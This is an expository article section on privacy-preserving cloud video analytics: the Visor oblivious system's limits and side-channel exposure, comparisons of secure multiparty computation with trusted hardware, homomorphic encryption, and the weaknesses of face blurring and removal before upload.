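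Poddar and colleagues also suggest ignoring everything outside a chosen area, such as the middle of a junction, to counter an attacker who deliberately exceeds the limit on objects. Unlike processing crowded frames separately, this does not reveal which frames are crowded, but it works only if the objects of interest stay within that area.

The network's architecture is public too, and only its weights are secret, so Visor does not protect an original design.

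Visor requires the operator to turn off hyperthreading, Intel's version of simultaneous multithreading. Turning it off slowed Visor by 5% and the ordinary service by 30%. The published overhead of 2 to 6 times compares Visor with the ordinary service running with hyperthreading on. In a cloud that had already turned it off for security reasons, the overhead would be roughly 1.4 to 4.2 times.

Visor's guarantee does not cover attacks that exploit timing, power use or speculative execution. Poddar and colleagues regard vulnerability to speculative execution attacks as a processor fault that the manufacturer has to fix. Leaving out timing attacks is more of a problem for a video service. Visor sends images to the GPU at a fixed rate, which removes the most obvious timing signal, but it does not hide differences in how long the network's layers take to run, like those Hunt and colleagues measured.

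### The same pipeline on today's hardware

Customers can now rent confidential hardware with far more memory. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) describes a confidential virtual machine on Google Cloud with 234 gigabytes of memory and an H100 GPU with another 80. The virtual machine has about 2,500 times the protected memory of Visor's enclave, and the H100 has about 27 times the memory of Visor's GPU. The 132 megabytes that exceeded SGX's protected memory would take up less than 0.1% of the virtual machine's memory.

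Commercial confidential GPUs can also replace Graviton, the proposed design that Visor relied on. In the systems Asad and Grunseid tested, the GPU releases its session keys only after both processors' attestations have been checked.

Oblivious code is still necessary despite better hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's confidential virtual machines, says their threat model excludes side channels and timing. It adds that AMD has introduced defences against particular attacks, including options for dividing the cache, but some risk remains. According to *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), SEV-SNP does not stop a host from tracking which memory pages a virtual machine uses, and AMD advises customers to write programs whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026) still lists access patterns in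 these machines as an open research topic.

Moving Visor to SEV-SNP could also expose it to the kind of ciphertext leak that Yuan and colleagues exploited. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* describes SNPeek, a tool that lets someone who controls the host see when the ciphertext in a memory location changes. Visor hides an object's position by making a copy at every step but letting only one copy take effect. The others write the old values back, so a host that checked often enough could see which step changed the buffer and infer the object's position. Nobody appears to have tested this on Visor.

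No one appears to have published a successor that makes a complete video service oblivious, or measured Visor on a current confidential GPU, so its overhead on modern hardware is uncertain. The slowdown caused by small enclaves should disappear, and a larger GPU would have room for more networks. But the H100 speeds up only the neural network, and in Visor the slowest stage was decoding, which ran on the CPU. On a modern machine, the CPU might limit the speed of the same design even more often than it did in 2020.

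### Dividing the computation among several servers

An alternative that needs no trusted hardware is *secure multiparty computation* (MPC), in which several servers compute a result together without any of them seeing the data. Suppose a pixel has the value 200. The camera can split it into three random-looking shares, such as 57, 190 and 209, which add up to 456, or 200 after subtracting 256. The servers can add such values by working on their shares separately, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and a neural network needs a great many multiplications.

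In *Evaluation of Methods for Privacy Preserving Edge Video Analytics*, Joseph and Ganapathy (2025) compared MPC with trusted hardware on five tasks that combine footage from several traffic cameras. They first tested different MPC methods on basic image operations. The best method used three servers and assumed that all of them follow the protocol and that no two work together to uncover the data. With protection against servers that break the protocol, finding the edges in one 256 × 256 pixel image required more than 100 gigabytes of communication, compared with 29 megabytes for the best method.

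| Task | Intel SGX | AWS Nitro | MPC | Data exchanged with MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a vehicle seen by another camera | 0.002 s | 0.001 s | 0.006 s | 218 kB |
| Compare two scenes | 0.003 s | 0.0012 s | 0.015 s | 0.36 MB |
| Count vehicles without duplicates | 0.025 s | 0.017 s | 0.033 s | 2.1 MB |
| Join two videos and recognise objects | Could not run | 4.1 s | 347.5 s | 5.08 GB |
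| Build a 3D scene and search it | Could not run | 7.3 s | 621.4 s | 8.56 GB |

MPC did well on the first three tasks because the cameras' own computers had already reduced each vehicle or scene to a short list of numbers, so the servers only had to compare the lists. When the servers had to run a neural network on the video itself, MPC took about 85 times as long as Nitro. SGX could not run these networks because it had too little memory and did not support ordinary machine-learning software. Visor avoided that problem by running its network on the GPU.

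The comparison is rough because the Nitro tests ran on a rented Arm server, while the MPC tests apparently ran on one desktop computer. If the MPC servers were in different places, network delays would also slow MPC. But Joseph and Ganapathy treat side channels in trusted hardware as out of scope, so their figures for SGX and Nitro exclude the slowdown from hiding memory accesses. If this slowdown were a factor of 2 to 6, as for Visor, trusted hardware would still be about 14 to 42 times as fast as MPC on the two heavy tasks.

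MPC has an advantage against co-located attackers because each server's memory accesses do not depend on the pixel values, so they reveal nothing about the picture. This protection is lost if the operators of two of the three servers collude, if one company runs both, or if one intruder breaks into both.

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server, which computes directly on encrypted numbers. In *PRICE* (2026), a computer near the camera extracts the important features of an image and encrypts them, the cloud classifies the encrypted features, and the nearby computer decrypts the answer. *PRICE* handles single images and leaves part of the work outside the cloud. Poddar and colleagues judged in 2020 that cryptographic methods were orders of magnitude slower than trusted hardware.

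Camera owners can also keep the video and share only the answers. *Enabling Secure and Scalable Data Analytics on Edge Devices* (Joseph, 2026) proposes a system in which the police, for example, could send a question to the owners of cameras near an accident. Each owner's computer analyses the footage and returns the result. It also publishes a short fingerprint of each recording so that later tampering can be detected. This avoids exposing the footage to other cloud tenants or the cloud operator, but every owner needs a computer that can run the analysis. Answering questions that require combining several videos again means choosing between MPC and trusted hardware.

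### Removing people before upload

A camera can also remove sensitive parts of the picture before sending it. Many companies blur faces, but this is less safe than it looks. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which spreads the information out without destroying it. In *Privacy Blur*, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) reversed the blurring done by two popular image libraries by searching for an image that produces the same blurred result. They assume that the attacker knows the exact software and settings, which is plausible when a company publishes its code.

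Pixelisation, which replaces each block of pixels with its average colour, resisted this attack when the blocks were large enough. Reducing a face of 64 × 64 pixels to a grid of 8 × 8 blocks leaves 64 colour values instead of 4,096, and many different faces would give the same result. An attacker may still recognise something with few possible values, such as a printed digit. Covering the area with a black box was safest but made the images less useful, especially for training software to recognise people's poses.

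*PRIVATEEDIT* (2026), a system for editing portraits in the cloud, also removes the face completely, and its designers argue that the uploaded image then contains no information about facial identity. The missing pixels reveal nothing, but the rest of the image may still identify the person. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a footballer who can be identified by shirt and number without the face.

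*MIRAGE: Full-Body Bystander Privacy for Smart Glasses* (2026, unrelated to Yan and Zhang's prompt-cache system) goes further by covering passers-by with grey rectangles before the video leaves the device. A cloud service then draws artificial people in their place, for which it needs the real people's poses and movements. Body proportions and gait can identify someone, so the device adjusts each pose to standard proportions and changes it slightly before sending it.

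*ComPrivDet* (2026) proposes a quick way to find the frames of a compressed video that contain faces or number plates, so that only those frames need filtering. But if later processing takes noticeably longer for those frames, an observer could tell when a face is in view. Visor was designed to fix this same weakness in earlier video services.

Filtering and obliviousness also protect different information. A traffic service can count cars without seeing the drivers, and a filter keeps their faces secret even if someone later breaks into the cloud. But the filter leaves a grey rectangle that moves across the picture where the person was. An attacker who traces outlines through memory accesses would recover the rectangle's position and size, and so would still know when someone came home. A camera owner who wants to hide movement as well as identity needs oblivious processing in the cloud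 or has to keep the video at home.
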